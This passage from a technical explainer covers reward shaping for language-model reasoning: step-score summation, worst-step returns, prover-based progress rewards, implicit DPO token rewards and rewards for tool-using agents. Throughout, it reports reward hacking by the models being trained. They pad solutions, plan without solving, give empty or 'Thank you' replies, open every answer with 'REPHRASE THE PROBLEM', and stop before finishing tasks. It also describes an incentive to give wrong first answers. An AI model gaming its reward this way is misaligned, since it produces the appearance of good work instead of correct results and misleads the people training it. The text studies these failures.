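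| Plus Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The figures for summed scores come from the first of five passes through the data, because performance got even worse later. Clip and Delta prevent the damage, but combining them with the reward for correct answers improves accuracy only slightly over using that reward alone. Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters, greedy accuracy on MATH changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points, and sampled accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

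The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists Clip and Delta among the remedies for repetition and excessive length. *rePIRL* (2026) fits its process reward model with the average reward per step instead of the sum to limit hacking. An average can't grow without limit, but padding that scores higher than the rest of the solution still raises it. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a solution enough times, the padded version had a higher average reward than the original.

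Developers who use step scores to choose among finished solutions commonly judge each solution by its worst step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to training. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. This replaces the sum of rewards with a different objective, so it isn't shaping.

The scorer was trained on the human labels in PRM800K to judge correctness, not future success. It set a record at the time for finding the first error in a solution, but summing its scores still failed. It gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to wrong steps in carrying it out, so the model learned to plan and never solve anything. Summing value estimates rewards padding especially strongly, but summing other kinds of step score causes problems too.

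Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the step scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training on the lowest step score remained stable for more than 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for this version, but the five results they list average 48.3%, the same as for a model trained only on checked answers. The version trained on the lowest step score matched that model's accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps.

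Even so, every run that relied on step scores alone eventually ended in hacking. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model began at training step 270 to give empty responses or write things like "Thank you." The scorer processes text from left to right, without information about whether more will follow, so it gave these openings high scores. Using the lowest step score may also favour very short responses, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

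Adding checked answers for about a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all the gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Training with checked answers can still collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with another model, training collapsed within five updates after long, repetitive responses began to reach correct answers.

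### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues treat step scores as values and reward the change from one step to the next. They measure this change with a second language model, which they call the prover. The reward for a step is positive if the prover is more likely to solve the problem after the step than before it.

The prover has to be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails from almost anywhere and a very strong one succeeds from almost anywhere, so neither helps distinguish good steps from bad ones. Suppose a step raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 10% to 20%. For a prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best, the chance rises from 34% to 59%, so the step earns 0.25. For one that makes 32 attempts, it rises only from 97% to nearly 100%, so the step earns 0.03.

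The model in training can't be its own prover, because rewarding its own progress produces the same update as rewarding the final answer. A similar problem arises with a separate prover if training credits a step with all the progress that follows it. The prover's intermediate estimates then cancel, leaving the final outcome minus its estimate for the solution before that step. That estimate is the same whichever step comes next, so it can't help the model choose between steps.

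Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own immediate progress. This gives the model new information, but the invariance theorem no longer applies, since a step that helps the prover may not help the model. They instead prove a lower bound on the improvement from one update. The bound is higher when the prover's scores vary more between the steps the model is likely to write, and lower when the steps that help the prover differ from those that help the model.

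For Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, accuracy on MATH was more than 7% higher with progress rewards than with a learned score for the final answer, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models. The gain seems to come from exploration. A reward for the final answer makes every step of a failed solution less likely, including good steps that a progress reward can reinforce.

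They also tried rewarding the prover's estimate of success itself. The model then began its answers with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Rephrasing doesn't bring the solution closer, but the prover could still solve the problem afterwards, so the step received a positive reward. Correct answers would have received more, but the model never stopped doing this.

Value and progress differ only by a number that depends on the solution so far, like the undetermined c(s) in comparisons from the same state. This number would cancel if training covered every possible next step. In practice, training samples only a few steps, and those steps get credit for a position that was already promising.

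More recent papers use the potential form with varying caution. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal reward that is positive while a proof is free of errors, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. The paper uses this ideal only as a guide to what a good step reward should look like, because the true values aren't available. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on how much longer a response is likely to run. It recommends keeping the potential fixed during training, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes with the model.

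### Token rewards implied by preference training

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Solving the previous section's formula for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt

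The constant again cancels in comparisons, so the trained model contains an implied reward. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implied reward is too.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the reward for a single token means. Let s be the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text after it. When training penalizes departures from the reference model, the best policy satisfies

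β log π\*(a|s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

and, without discounting,

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V\*(s′)

Here V\* and Q\* include the penalty. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

β log[π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

The implied token reward is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with the optimal value as the potential. This is again the optimal advantage, adjusted for the penalty.

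Suppose the bridge in the earlier example opened in 1937, and the model writes the year in two tokens. The first is "19" or "18" and the second is "37" or "73", and the reference model gives all four possible years equal probability. The true reward is 1 for finishing the correct year and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.2.

| Token | True reward | V\* before | V\* after | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
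| "19" | 0 | 0.727 | 0.863 | 0.136 |
| "18" | 0 | 0.727 | 0 | −0.727 |
| "37" after "19" | 1 | 0.863 | 0 | 0.137 |
| "73" after "19" | 0 | 0.863 | 0 | −0.863 |
| Either token after "18" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct year totals 0.273 and every other year totals −0.727, so the difference is still 1. The implied reward also assigns the penalty to the token that made the answer wrong, although people compared only complete answers.

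The derivation assumes that both responses in a pair start from the same prompt and run to the end, that people's choices between them follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the trained model is the exact optimum. In practice, DPO trains on a limited number of responses, which provide little information about a token that appears in none of them.

Rafailov and colleagues checked the token rewards only by looking at examples. In one, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. Both errors were identifiable from the implied rewards. They also searched for responses to which the trained model assigned high probability, which by their result amounts to using the learned reward to guide the search. Keeping five candidates at a time improved the summaries, but keeping more made them worse and extremely long.

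Larger tests are less encouraging. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a maths solution. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a DPO model got an average F1 score of 23.2 out of 100 with implied rewards summed from the start of the solution, and 27.8 with each step scored only on its own tokens. An implicit process reward model, which learns from whether final answers are correct, got 23.8 and 25.4. The scorer that Cheng and colleagues trained on human step labels got 57.5, though its training data and methods also differed in other ways.

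Scoring steps separately improves the results, as the derivation predicts. The sum of the rewards from the start measures how promising the whole solution still is, while the sum over one step's tokens measures how much that step changed it. But the low scores suggest that real DPO models are far from the ideal optimum.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that implicit token rewards can fit their training data as well as explicit step scores, but often generalize poorly. The paper scores whole turns of a conversation instead. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains on whole attempts with a version of DPO and derives a reward for each step. In its experiments on multi-turn tasks, token-level rewards worked less well, apparently because they were too noisy.

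### Agents that use tools

An agent that searches files or edits a video may take many actions before it produces anything that can be checked, so step rewards are attractive. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent received a process reward for habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on it. After 30 updates, the process reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. Lowering the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, and the agent retained the useful habits.

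A small weight on the added reward doesn't always prevent collapse. Many of these agents train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which divides reward differences between attempts by their spread, the rescaling described in the previous section. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) rewarded agents for improvements in how well they predicted their next observation. These changes cancel over an episode, so with a weight of λ they can alter its total reward by at most λ, but the agents still collapsed.

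When every attempt in a group failed, the outcome rewards were all the same, so dividing by the spread cancelled λ and lowering it made no difference. For example, if the changes in prediction score are +0.3 and −0.3, the shaping rewards are +0.03 and −0.03 with λ = 0.1, and +0.003 and −0.003 with λ = 0.01. Dividing by the spread turns both pairs into +1 and −1. One run collapsed even though λ had already fallen to about 0.07. The potential also depended on the agent's own predictions, which the paper gives as a separate reason why the invariance theorem doesn't apply.

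*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea of rewarding change to train agents that answer questions about images by writing code, for example to enlarge part of a picture. During training, the agent is interrupted just before the code runs and has to give a short answer. It answers again after seeing the result and reasoning about it. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first.

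| First answer | Second answer | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 2 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −2 |

The sum rewards an agent for settling on an answer before it has looked closely. When Feng and colleagues trained an agent on the sum, its accuracy rose fastest at first, then levelled off and ended below that of an agent trained on final answers alone. On five benchmarks, the version with the sum averaged 67.5%, while the full method averaged 72.0%. Both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 60.4% before training.

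Feng and colleagues note that the difference has the form of potential-based shaping without discounting, but they don't claim that the theorem guarantees their results. They apply the reward to a whole attempt after GRPO has rescaled the reward, and a forced answer gives only a rough estimate of value. Their weight for the tool reward, 0.15 compared with 1 for the final answer, does keep its effect because they apply it after the rescaling.

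The method also departs from the theorem because the first answer comes after the agent has done some reasoning, so the agent can influence it. An agent that reasons its way to a wrong answer and then corrects it with the tool earns 2, while one that was right all along earns 0. The reported gains in accuracy don't suggest that agents learned to exploit this. Forcing a third answer, before any reasoning, would remove the incentive to give a wrong first answer. But all attempts at a question would then start from the same score, so the total tool reward would differ from the score of the last answer only by a constant and would add almost nothing to the reward for the final answer.
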